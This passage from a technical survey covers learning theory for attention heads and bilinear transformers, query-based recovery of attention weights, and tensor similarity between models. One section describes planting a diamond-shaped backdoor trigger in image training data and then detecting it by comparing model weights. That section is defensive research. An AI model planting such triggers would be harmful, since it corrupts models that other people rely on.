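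The limit is the same as in the quadratic case, with T held constant. On a new input, the student's and the teacher's scores are then approximately Gaussian, and two numbers are enough to compute the test error: the student's squared size tr(S²)/d and its overlap with the teacher tr(SS₀)/d. Minimizing a function of six variables gives both numbers. The trained matrix has the eigenvalues of

η · max(S₀ + δZ − εI, 0)

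Apart from the factor η, this is the same thresholded noisy copy of the teacher's matrix as in Erba and colleagues' theorem, with noise level δ and threshold ε. Weight decay therefore produces a low-rank attention matrix, and students whose width exceeds the rank of the solution all reach the same error.

The factor η, which rescales all the eigenvalues, appears because the label noise is inside the softmax. The quadratic network has no such factor. Suppose two scores differ by 2, which gives the larger one a weight of 0.88. If noise changes the difference to 4 or 0 with equal probability, the average weight is 0.74, which corresponds to a difference of only 1.05. A student with plenty of data therefore does better by shrinking its scores.

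Training the entries of S directly, with a penalty on their squares, gives worse results than training W, although a freely chosen S can represent more functions than WᵀW. In simulations with d = 100 and a teacher of rank 5, the student that trained W had lower test error at every sample size, even with the best penalty for each method. If the teacher's rank p₀ is much smaller than d, training W needs on the order of p₀d examples, compared with d² for training S directly.

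### Why the softmax costs one equation per sequence

For vanishing weight decay and fewer examples than the interpolation threshold, the softmax problem reduces to linear attention, in which the learner observes the scores directly. With two tokens, a tied head has three scores, s₁₁, s₁₂ and s₂₂. The attention weights of the first token determine s₁₁ − s₁₂, and those of the second determine s₂₂ − s₁₂. Adding the same number to all three scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the labels provide two equations, whereas linear attention would provide three.

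For T tokens, the scores form a symmetric matrix with T(T+1)/2 distinct entries. The softmax determines each row only up to an additive constant, but symmetry forces these constants to be equal, so each sequence gives only one equation fewer than the number of distinct entries. Below the interpolation threshold, the student fits all the labels exactly and behaves like a quadratic network with (T² + T − 2)/2 examples per sequence. Dividing the quadratic network's thresholds by this number therefore gives the thresholds for attention, counted in sequences. The table gives the results for d = 300, a noiseless teacher of rank 60 with random weights, and vanishing weight decay.

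| Tokens per sequence | Equations per sequence | Sequences until the student recovers the teacher | Sequences until only one matrix fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 11,500 | 15,300 |
| 4 | 9 | about 2,600 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 54 | about 430 | about 570 |

A single token gives no equations, because its attention weight is always 1.

### What is proved about the trained head

Boncoraglio and colleagues prove the nuclear-norm equivalence in full, but they state the formulas for the error and the spectrum as claims, with only a proof sketch. The thresholds follow from these claims. Two steps of the sketch are incomplete. It replaces the matrices built from the data with independent Gaussian ones, which earlier work has justified only for one token. It also uses an approximate message passing argument that is valid for a non-convex loss only if a stability condition holds. They checked numerically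 that the condition held in every case they plotted.

The most important difference from the quadratic network is that the softmax makes the squared error non-convex in S. The loss of linear attention with tied weights is convex in S for any number of tokens, so the proof that a wide quadratic network has no spurious minima applies to it at width d. With the softmax, suppose a token should receive a weight of 0.9 but its score is 10 below that of the only other token. Its weight is then about 0.00005, and the slope of the loss with respect to the score is only about 0.00008, so gradient descent barely moves. The claims therefore describe the global minimum but do not guarantee that training finds it. In simulations with d = 100, Adam did reach the predicted test error and training loss.

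In this setting the learner could avoid the problem, because the attention weights are visible. Their logarithms give the score differences, and fitting those by least squares is a convex problem in S. The same method can't be used for a head inside a trained network, because there are no labels for its attention weights.

The results on power-law teachers depend on a further conjecture, that the formulas hold when n is not proportional to d². Under this conjecture, Boncoraglio and colleagues obtain the same exponents that Defilippis and colleagues derived for quadratic networks, but here the exponents describe the error above a floor created by label noise. The simulations at d = 200 agree.

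### Many scores at once: attention-indexed models

A theory of a transformer's loss has to handle the scores of its many heads together. Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues introduced attention-indexed models for this purpose in 2025. In these models, the loss can be any function of a fixed number of scores xᵢᵀSₖxⱼ/√d, where the matrices S₁, …, S_K can belong to a student or a teacher.

Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*, prove that when d is large, the average loss on Gaussian inputs depends only on the traces tr(Sₖ)/√d, tr(SₖSₗᵀ)/d and tr(SₖSₗ)/d, provided that no single direction dominates any matrix. This means that each matrix's largest singular value is negligible compared with the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under this condition, all the scores are jointly Gaussian, and their means and covariances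 depend only on these traces. The condition excludes heads of fixed small rank, just as the error formula for quadratic networks excludes a teacher with one or two neurons.

This doesn't mean that training can be followed through these traces alone. The flow for a quadratic network with teacher matrix T shows why. From dS/dt = TS + ST − 2S², it follows that

d/dt tr(TS) = 2 tr(T²S) − 2 tr(TS²)

so the overlap depends on traces of three matrices, which in turn depend on traces of four, and so on. Xu and colleagues prove that for a tied head, stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step follows an infinite system of such equations. Cutting off the system at M factors produces an error that shrinks exponentially with M. The proof requires a step size of at most order 1/(d log d) and enough weight decay to keep the weights bounded.

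### How tying changes what the head learns

The same matrix can be trained directly as S or in factored form as WWᵀ or UVᵀ, and the choice affects whether learning starts. Xu and colleagues initialise the student without any information about the teacher and ask how many examples it needs before their overlap reaches a fixed value. They measure the overlap after removing each matrix's component along the identity.

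When the label is the square of the teacher's score, it is the same for S and −S. The initial gradient of a student that trains S directly therefore favours neither, and the student stays uninformed for at least the order of d² log d examples. A tied student has a nonzero gradient at the start, because its matrix and the teacher's both have a positive trace, so both scores tend to be high when the input vector is long. The size of this gradient is proportional to the student's own trace, much as the growth of a direction in a quadratic network is proportional to its current size. The tied student's overlap reaches the fixed value after on the order of d² log d examples, or about 1.6 million for d = 512, ignoring constants. In simulations with d = 400 and one token, both students learned from linear labels, but only the tied one learned from labels of degree two and three.

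An untied head UVᵀ behaves in a third way. The average of its scores, tr(UVᵀ)/√d, changes about d times faster than its overlap with the teacher. It therefore settles first, at a value that minimizes the loss given what the student knows, and learning begins from there. For one token and squared error, the head learns on the d² log d scale if

E[σ′(Z₁)] · E[σ*′(Z₂)] ≠ 0

where σ and σ* are the functions that the student and the teacher apply to their scores Z₁ and Z₂, and E is the average over inputs. Shifting the average can make the student's factor nonzero, but the teacher's is fixed. For labels of the form (z² − 1)/√2, the teacher's factor is proportional to its average score, so if that average is zero, the student stalls. Simulations with d = 800 showed such delays for labels of degree two and three. The theory doesn't yet predict how long the delays last.

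These results concern the start of learning, with unlimited fresh data. They do not contradict the landscape theorems, because the squared error is not convex in S when the labels are the square of the score.

### The number of matrices grows exponentially with depth

Xu and colleagues argue that attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers, belong to the class whatever their depth. In such a network, every layer adds the outputs of its H heads to its input. In the second layer, each of the two vectors in a score is therefore the original token plus H averages, each transformed by a value matrix. Multiplying out gives scores of the original tokens with the matrices

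S, VᵢS, SVⱼᵀ and VᵢSVⱼᵀ

where S is the head's own matrix and i and j run over the heads of the first layer. This makes 1 + 2H + H² effective matrices for one head. The softmax functions of the first layer multiply these scores, and they depend only on scores that are already in the list.

Xu and colleagues write out the second layer and show by induction that the number of effective matrices stays finite. The same expansion gives the number for any layer m. At each of the m − 1 earlier layers, a token's information either skips the layer or passes through one of its H heads, so it can take (1 + H)^(m−1) routes. An attention score combines the vectors of two tokens, so a head in layer m needs (1 + H)^(2(m−1)) effective matrices. With eight heads per layer, that is 81 matrices for a head in layer 2 and 6,561 for a head in layer 3.

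| Layer | Effective matrices for one head |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 81 |
| 3 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 531,441 |
| 6 | about 3.5 billion |

The theorem holds for a fixed number of matrices as d grows, so it covers any given depth in the limit, but at realistic sizes the reduction soon stops making the problem smaller. With eight heads per layer, the first two layers need 656 matrices, so a student and a teacher together have 1,312, and the formula for the loss involves about 1.7 million pairwise traces. If d = 512 and r = 64, the student has only about 2.1 million weights. The effective matrices are also far from independent, since they are all products of the same few weight matrices.

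Belonging to the class also determines only what the loss depends on, not how training proceeds. Xu and colleagues analyse training for a single layer with tied or untied products, and leave the dynamics of queries, keys and values in a deep transformer to future work.

### Exact recovery from chosen inputs

Training has to work with the examples it gets. A learner that can choose the inputs and read off exact outputs has a much easier task, and in this setting there are complete proofs for softmax attention. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, study a head that reads a sequence with its last token as the query and outputs one number,

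f(X) = Σᵢ αᵢ (xᵢᵀv)

where the weights αᵢ are the softmax of the scores xᵢᵀBx_N and v is a vector of value weights. Their algorithm recovers B and v with d + d² queries if v is not zero.

With a single token, the attention weight is 1 and the output is xᵀv, so d queries reveal v. For B, the learner sends the two tokens u + eⱼ and eⱼ, where eⱼ is a unit vector. The two scores differ by uᵀBeⱼ, so the output is

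vⱼ + g(uᵀBeⱼ) · uᵀv, with g(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

The only unknown is uᵀBeⱼ, and we can find it by inverting g. For example, let v₁ = 1 and B₁₁ = 0.5, and send the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0). The output is 1.6225, so the attention weight on the first token is 0.6225, and ln(0.6225/0.3775) = 0.5. Each query gives one linear equation, and d of them determine a column of B. For d = 512, the total is 262,656 queries.

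If B has rank r, on the order of rd queries are enough. The learner queries a + b and b, where a and b are random Gaussian vectors, to obtain aᵀBb. These inputs remove the softmax, leaving only low-rank matrix recovery. Among the matrices that fit all the answers, the learner then chooses the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Vanishing weight decay solves the same problem in an untied linear head, and the saving comes from low rank in both cases. The theorem does not specify the constant, so the number of queries can't be compared with the 61,440 free parameters of a rank-64 matrix.

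Inverting g amplifies errors when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues scale the inputs to avoid this and prove that approximate outputs also suffice, but their bound requires very accurate outputs. For example, suppose that d = 512, the squared entries of B sum to at most 100, and the nonzero entries of v are at least 0.1 in absolute value. To recover B with a total error of 0.1, the bound requires outputs accurate to about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

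### MLP layers and several heads

When an MLP follows the attention head, the head's output can't be observed directly. For a ReLU MLP without biases, Bhattamishra and colleagues subtract the model's output on −X from its output on X. Negating every token leaves the attention weights unchanged, and ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the difference is the output of an attention head with no MLP. This recovers B, but learning the MLP's weights requires a separate algorithm, which they assume exists.

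For a bilinear MLP that reads only the attention output, this trick fails because the MLP's output is the same for z and −z. But the MLP itself becomes easy. If it outputs zᵀSz, single-token queries determine S exactly with d(d+1)/2 queries, by the formulas for f(eⱼ) and f(eⱼ + eₖ). With the tokens u + eⱼ and eⱼ, the output is then

Sⱼⱼ + 2α·uᵀSeⱼ + α²·uᵀSu

where α is the attention weight on the first token. If uᵀSeⱼ and uᵀSu have the same sign, this expression has only one solution for α between 0 and 1. The learner can always arrange this by replacing u with −u, which flips the sign of one term and not the other. So a one-layer model with a softmax head and a bilinear MLP with one output is exactly learnable from about 1.5d² queries, with no assumed algorithm for the MLP, as long as S is not zero.

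With several heads, the parameters are no longer unique. Two heads with the same matrix B and value vectors v₁ and v₂ compute the same function as one head with v₁ + v₂. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that once such heads are merged and those whose value vectors cancel are deleted, the function determines every remaining pair (B_h, v_h) up to order. Quadratic neurons, by contrast, can be rotated into one another without changing the function. Without the softmax, heads would have a similar freedom, since the pairs (B₁, v₁) and (B₂, v₂) could be replaced by (½(B₁ + B₂), v₁ + v₂) and (½(B₁ − B₂), v₁ − v₂).

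To separate the heads, Kim and Kim repeat a token. They send one token q + tu followed by m copies of q, and subtract the output for q alone. The result is

R(m) = Σ_h c_h r_h/(m + r_h)

where r_h is the exponential of t·uᵀB_h q, and c_h = t·uᵀv_h. For H heads, the values R(1), …, R(2H) determine all the r_h and c_h, though not which belongs to which head in other queries. Further queries with sums of the chosen vectors match them up. With exact arithmetic, the method uses 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, which for eight heads and d = 512 is about 8.4 million.

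Exactness matters here. With c = 1, two heads with r = 1 and r = 1.1 give an R(m) within 0.0006 of that of two heads that both have r = 1.05, for every m. Kim and Kim prove that a small enough output error causes at most a proportional parameter error, but the factor depends on the model, and they construct a pair of heads to show that it has no general upper limit.

### Text and joint training

All the training results assume Gaussian tokens and a teacher with the same architecture as the student. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is too small to determine the quadratic forms in the MLP layers. Attention avoids this problem because each score depends on a pair of tokens, and if the embeddings span all 512 dimensions, the pairs determine all 262,144 entries of B. In text, however, some pairs are common and others almost never occur, so a trained head may have learned only part of B reliably.

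The spectra O'Desky measured do not show the exact zeros that weight decay produces in the tied theory. In all 9,512 heads, the symmetric part of B has 2r nonzero eigenvalues, which is possible only if B has its full rank r. O'Desky also reports that the trained matrices generally have a large effective rank, a measure that discounts small eigenvalues. These results do not contradict the theory, which predicts zeros only when the head is wider than the unrestricted solution requires, because real heads are much narrower than d. But the low rank of an attention matrix in a language model therefore comes from the choice of r and is not evidence for the effect of weight decay.

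The models also train one matrix at a time. Boncoraglio and colleagues fix the value matrix to the identity. The query algorithms recover the values and the scores together, but they need exact outputs for inputs such as repeated or nearly identical vectors, which a training set of text does not contain. A user of a language model cannot run these algorithms, because they need arbitrary real vectors as inputs and the user can send only tokens from the vocabulary. A researcher with access to the weights could run them on a layer, but can simply compute B as QᵀK.

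## A whole bilinear transformer: what its algebra makes exact

The theory of attention in the previous section needed workarounds for the softmax. A bilinear transformer has no softmax and uses only sums and products in every layer, so the whole network is one polynomial in its inputs.

### Attention as a product of two scores

The MLP layers are the bilinear layers D(Lx ⊙ Rx) of the earlier sections. For attention, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give each head two query matrices and two key matrices. The weight that position i places on position j is the product of two linear scores:

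aᵢⱼ = (Q₁xᵢ · K₁xⱼ)(Q₂xᵢ · K₂xⱼ)

The head outputs the sum of aᵢⱼVxⱼ over the current and all earlier positions. Two scores of 2 and −1.5 give a weight of −3. Unlike softmax weights, these weights can be negative and have no upper limit. Each weight is also a difference of two squares, by the identity for ab, so the head applies a quadratic activation to its scores.

Each score is linear in xᵢ and in xⱼ, so it has degree two. The product of two scores has degree four, and multiplying by Vxⱼ raises the degree to five. Stacking layers multiplies their degrees. The residual stream adds each layer's output to its input, so the polynomial also contains terms of lower degree.

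| Layers | Highest degree |
|---|---|
| One attention layer | 5 |
| One attention layer and one MLP layer | 10 |
| Two attention layers | 25 |
| Two attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer | 100 |
| Twelve such pairs, as many as in GPT-2 small | 10¹² |

Doubling every input vector multiplies the output of one attention layer by 32 and the highest-degree terms in the output of two stacked layers by about 34 million. Ordinary transformers keep their activations in range by normalizing them before each layer, which takes a square root and a division. The language model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalizes only once, just before the final linear map, by dividing the whole sequence by one number computed from the vector at the first position. That position can attend only to itself, so the number depends only on the first token.

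Logan Riggs Smith, one of their senior authors, found that a model of about 500 million parameters with both replacements needed about 4% more batches of text than a standard model to reach the same loss. He considers anything from 15% worse to 10% better plausible.

The product form makes a single head easy to identify. Let B₁ = Q₁ᵀK₁ and B₂ = Q₂ᵀK₂. If both matrices have rank 2 or more, neither score factors further. Polynomials factor uniquely, so the attention weights aᵢⱼ determine B₁ and B₂ up to order and scale. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) describes which parameters compute the same function in networks of several attention layers without normalization. The result holds for almost all parameters and any depth, but the networks have no MLP layers.

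### Comparing two quadratic forms

Tensor similarity compares two polynomial models using only their weights. A model of degree n has a weight tensor with n input slots, and putting x into every slot gives the output. Because every slot receives the same x, only the average of the tensor over all n! slot orders affects the function. For a quadratic form, this average is the symmetric part ½(B + Bᵀ). By a classical result, symmetric tensors and polynomials correspond one to one.

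The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two symmetrized tensors:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩⟨B, B⟩)

In the simplest version, ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the similarity is 1 exactly when one tensor is a positive multiple of the other, which means the two functions are proportional.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also define ⟨A, B⟩ as the average of f(x)g(x) over standard Gaussian inputs, where f and g are the two models' functions. This average has an exact formula in the weights. For two quadratic forms with interaction matrices S and T, it is

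2⟨S, T⟩ + tr S · tr T

Setting both arguments to S − T gives the average squared error of a quadratic student on Gaussian data. Higher degrees add more terms of the same kind, which sum out pairs of slots within one tensor.

| First function | Second function | Entry-by-entry similarity | Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁² + x₂² | x₁² | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2x₁² + x₂² | x₂² | 0.45 | 0.66 |
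| x₁² | x₂² | 0 | 0.33 |
| x₁x₂ | x₁² | 0 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | −3x₁x₂ | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, S has diagonal entries 2 and 1, and T has 1 and 0. So ⟨S, T⟩ = 2 and the traces are 3 and 1, which makes the Gaussian average 2·2 + 3·1 = 7. The same formula gives 19 for the first function with itself and 3 for the second with itself, so their cosine similarity is 7/√(19·3) ≈ 0.93.

The two versions can differ greatly in high dimensions. With 300 inputs, let one function add up the squares of the first 150 and the other the squares of the last 150. Their entry-by-entry similarity is 0 because they depend on different inputs, but their Gaussian similarity is 0.987 because both outputs are close to 150 on almost every input. For quadratic forms, the entry-by-entry similarity equals the correlation between the two outputs on Gaussian inputs, which subtracts the mean of each output. The entry-by-entry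 similarity is therefore more informative when the outputs are mostly positive.

### From one layer to a stack

The weight tensor of a deep model is far too large to write down. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids building it by working through the layers one at a time, and tensor similarity uses the same method.

The calculation keeps one matrix G, which records how much each output of the first model's current layer overlaps with each output of the second model's. At the input, G is the identity. If the next layers of the two models are D, L, R and D′, L′, R′, the new matrix is

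D[(LGL′ᵀ) ⊙ (RGR′ᵀ) + (LGR′ᵀ) ⊙ (RGL′ᵀ)]D′ᵀ

The first product pairs L with L′ and R with R′, and the second pairs L with R′ and R with L′. Adding the two products symmetrizes the layer. After the last layer, the trace of G is the inner product of the two models. With 2,048 hidden units per layer, the largest matrix in the calculation has about 4 million entries. The algorithm leaves out the trace terms, so for one layer it computes twice the entry-by-entry inner product, not the Gaussian average.

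The guarantee is weaker for a stack of layers. The calculation symmetrizes each layer separately, because symmetrizing over all slots of the deep tensor would destroy the layer structure that keeps it small. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain this restriction in their appendix, although they state the guarantee for deep models without it. Two models can then compute the same function and still score 0. For example, one stack can compute x₁²x₂² by squaring x₁x₂, and another by multiplying x₁² and x₂². After the first layer, G contains the overlaps of x₁x₂ with x₁² and with x₂², which are both 0, so the final score is 0. Usevich and colleagues constructed two stacks that compute the same function to show that weights need not be unique, and those stacks score 0.41.

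If the score is 1, the two stacks still compute proportional functions. A lower score means that the functions differ in single-layer models, but not necessarily in deeper ones. This limitation matters most for models trained from different random starts, which may build the same function from different intermediate results. Checkpoints from one training run are safer to compare, because their layers change gradually.

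### Forgetting and backdoors on house numbers

Most of the experiments use a single layer, where the score is exact. Besides the modular-addition layer described earlier, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a bilinear layer with 256 hidden units on about 73,000 greyscale photographs of house numbers from the SVHN data set. They first trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then added one digit at a time. Once all ten digits were included, they continued training on the full set as a control, then removed the 9s, and finally put them back. Validation accuracy was between 83% and 85% at every stage.

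A model forgets the 9s after they are removed from its training data, and tensor similarity located this change in the output for "9". When only the weights for that output are compared, the checkpoints fall into two groups with almost no similarity to each other. One contains every stage trained without 9s, including the one after their removal, and the other contains every stage trained with them. Two standard measures, one based on the model's outputs and one on its raw weights, showed a much weaker pattern.

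They then trained a second model from a different random start and took the difference between its weight tensors from before and after it learned the 9s. This difference isolates what the model gained by learning 9s. The second model's similarity to the first fell when the 9s were removed and recovered when they returned. This is a good example of what exact algebra offers, because the raw weights of the two models have no common basis for comparison.

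In the backdoor experiment, they put a small black diamond in the upper right corner of 10% of the training images and labelled those images "9". The model learned to answer "9" for 96% of images with the diamond. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 85% in training and 81% in testing, so ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor. To see which similarity measures detect the change, they grouped the checkpoints into those from before and after the backdoor, then subtracted the average similarity between the groups from the average similarity within each group.

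| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all outputs | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The output-based measure does best with the diamond, but using it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images and gives a clear signal for output "9". A researcher who didn't know the target could check all ten outputs.

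However, the method compares a model with an earlier, trusted copy of itself. Fine-tuning on harmless new data also changes the function, so low similarity alone does not show that a model has a backdoor. For one layer, the difference between the two interaction matrices for "9" is also an interaction matrix, so its eigenvectors could be drawn as images to look for the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to particular components.

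### A language model with two attention layers

For text, they trained a transformer with two bilinear attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. It has about 2.9 million parameters, 0.8 million of them in the attention layers, and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Training on 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text, took five hours on one graphics card. They saved 101 checkpoints, used five measures to compare every pair, and tracked how well the model predicted common short sequences of tokens.

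Four of the measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. Tensor similarity showed several blocks with sharp boundaries, while the predictions of short sequences kept changing through most of training. This suggests the weights pass through stages that the other measures don't detect. But the experiment doesn't show what the model learns at each boundary.

One of the four measures compared the model's outputs on Gaussian inputs, and it disagreed with tensor similarity. The two should have agreed if tensor similarity were the Gaussian average. The missing trace terms and the layer-by-layer symmetrization may explain the difference, as may the polynomial's degree of 25. The average of (x²⁵)² over Gaussian inputs comes mainly from values of x around 7 standard deviations from zero, and a sample of a billion draws would probably contain none. For x², the corresponding value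 is 2 standard deviations. Terms that spread their degree over many coordinates are less extreme, but in a deep model a formula and a sampled estimate can still differ.

None of the experiments combine bilinear MLP layers with attention. The image models have a bilinear MLP layer but no attention, and the language model has attention but no MLP layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest adding bilinear MLPs as future work.

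### Are Gaussian inputs the right standard?

To test how much the choice of inputs matters, they trained small bilinear layers to find the second-largest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions, including uniform, correlated and mostly zero ones, and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the outputs on the data. The correlation between the two measures was above 0.9 for eight distributions and 0.61 for the ninth, in which the fourth number was always −10.

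Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain the exception by noting that the fourth number is almost never the answer, so many weights have no effect on the result. On distributions that are symmetric around zero, the models were right only about half the time or less, because xᵀSx is the same for x and −x. The test is also small, with four inputs compared with the hundreds of dimensions in a language model.

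The exception probably resembles real activations more than the other eight do. If a language model's layer reads only the current token, many quadratic forms are zero on every token in the vocabulary, and adding any of them changes the weight-based score without changing an output. For example, the functions x₁² and x₁² + 5x₂² are identical on data where x₂ is always zero, but their entry-by-entry similarity is 0.20 and their Gaussian similarity is 0.49.

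One remedy keeps the algebra exact. If the inputs are Gaussian with the covariance matrix Σ of the real activations, the average for two quadratic forms becomes

2 tr(SΣTΣ) + tr(SΣ) · tr(TΣ)

This removes the weights on directions that never occur in the data. In the layer-by-layer calculation, it only changes the starting matrix G from the identity to Σ, which the general definition of tensor similarity allows. It still ignores everything about the activations beyond their covariance, such as whether a feature is usually absent but occasionally strong.

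But a score that uses the data's covariance misses behaviour that the data don't trigger, and finding such behaviour was the reason for wanting a measure without data. A backdoor that responds to a direction absent from ordinary inputs would not affect the score. Weighting all directions equally is better for finding hidden behaviour, while using the data's covariance is better for checking whether two models treat ordinary text alike.

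### Removing dimensions from a stack

The layer-by-layer calculation can also simplify a model. At each connection between layers, Dooms and colleagues compute a matrix that measures how much each direction contributes to the complete weight tensor, accounting for all layers above and below. They then delete the directions that contribute least. If those contributions are small enough, a bound guarantees that the weight tensor changes by at most a chosen fraction of its size.

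They tested this on a stack of three bilinear layers with 256 dimensions, trained on house numbers to about 85% accuracy. Removing about 70% of the dimensions didn't lower the accuracy, and removing 90% lowered it slightly. The four connections had 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7 effective dimensions. An ordinary singular value decomposition gave 83, 166, 101 and 229, so it missed most of this structure. At depths of one to four layers, the bilinear models were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks.

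The low rank was observed in trained models, and no theorem predicts it for a stack. It arises because about 90% of the interaction weight in the first two layers pairs an input with the constant 1, which makes those layers nearly linear and the model close to a single bilinear layer on top of a linear map. This allowed Dooms and colleagues to trace the last layer's top eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits, much as Pearce and colleagues had found for single-layer models. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with more complicated interactions between layers to be harder to interpret. Their bound limits the change in the weight tensor, and they leave bounding the change in the loss to future work.

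### No theorem about training the whole model

A literature search turned up no theorem on the loss landscape, the rank of trained solutions or the test error of a complete bilinear transformer. The closest result is in *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025), which combines bilinear MLP layers with linear attention. Linear attention uses one linear score for each pair of positions instead of a product of two scores.

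Sun and colleagues study in-context learning. Each prompt contains n Gaussian inputs with their labels, plus one input without a label. A new random quadratic function generates the labels in every prompt, so the network can't store the function in its weights and has to infer it from the examples. They prove that linear attention alone, at any depth, does no better than the best linear prediction. A bilinear layer fixes this by computing all products of two input coordinates. The attention layer can then take one step of gradient descent on a linear regression over those products.

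For d inputs there are (d+1)(d+2)/2 features of degree at most two, and each one that doesn't fit into the embedding adds at least 1 to the loss. With 512 inputs, a single block would need an embedding of 131,841 dimensions to fit them all. If the embedding is wide enough, the loss falls in proportion to 1/n. Sun and colleagues put it at about d²/(2n), which looks too small, because a single gradient step estimates each of roughly d²/2 coefficients with an error variance of about d²/(2n). The total should be nearer d⁴/(4n).

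The theorem covers a two-stage procedure that finds the best bilinear layer for fixed attention weights, then the best attention weights for that layer. It assumes that each stage finds its exact optimum, so it is not a guarantee for gradient descent. For several blocks, Sun and colleagues show only that suitable weights exist. With an embedding of 2d + 1 dimensions, each block can handle some of the products and pass on its partial estimate. In their experiments with three and four inputs, trained models improved with depth, including in a case with 15 features and only 12 embedding dimensions.

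Other theorems cover individual parts or different architectures:

- *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proves that a single linear attention layer reaches zero training error and generalizes to new data, provided that the training data are varied enough.
- *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves fast convergence for one softmax head with an MLP layer and residual connections, given a suitable starting point.
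- *Transformers Learn Nonlinear Features In Context* (2024) proves that there are no spurious local minima in an idealized model of in-context learning with infinitely many neurons.

Results for several layers are rarer. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) considers several layers and mentions only two earlier studies of training in multilayer softmax models, both of which train the attention layers one at a time.

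A simple calculation suggests that bilinear attention is harder to start training than the layers with guarantees. A head's output is a product of six weight matrices, two each for queries and keys, and one each for values and the output. If all its weights have size a and biases are left out, the output is of order a⁶ and the gradient of order a⁵. The time to grow from a small start is then proportional to 1/a⁴, compared with 1/a for a bilinear unit and ln(1/a) for a quadratic neuron. A softmax head avoids this problem because it averages the earlier tokens even when all its scores are zero, so at the start its output depends on only two small matrices. Weight decay also makes zero a local minimum for a bilinear head, as it does for a bilinear unit whose three weight vectors are all trained. Optimizers that rescale each step, such as AdamW and the Muon optimizer used for the language model,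 reduce the delay, but the landscape theorems for one layer don't cover these optimizers.

### Sharkey's hopes after three years

Comparing circuits in different models is the best supported of the hopes Sharkey set out in 2023, because tensor similarity does this exactly for single layers. Another hope, inferring behaviour without running the model, has had one modest success in the backdoor experiment, which detects a change in behaviour but does not identify the new behaviour.

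A theory of learning now exists for single quadratic layers, but nobody has extended it to a whole bilinear transformer, so we still can't predict which circuits will emerge in one.

His most speculative idea was that researchers might understand a model's many features through a smaller set of parts that the model builds them from. Progress on this has been slow. In 2026, Riggs Smith recommended bilinear transformers to researchers working on interpretability and learning theory, but said he could not yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. He was finding even a single language task and some toy algorithmic tasks very hard. He thinks anyone who can't explain a task in these models is confused about the problem itself, because the models are the easier case. One obstacle he describes is that removing dimensions leaves fewer directions in each layer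 but dense connections between them, so a direction in a late layer still depends on many in earlier layers.
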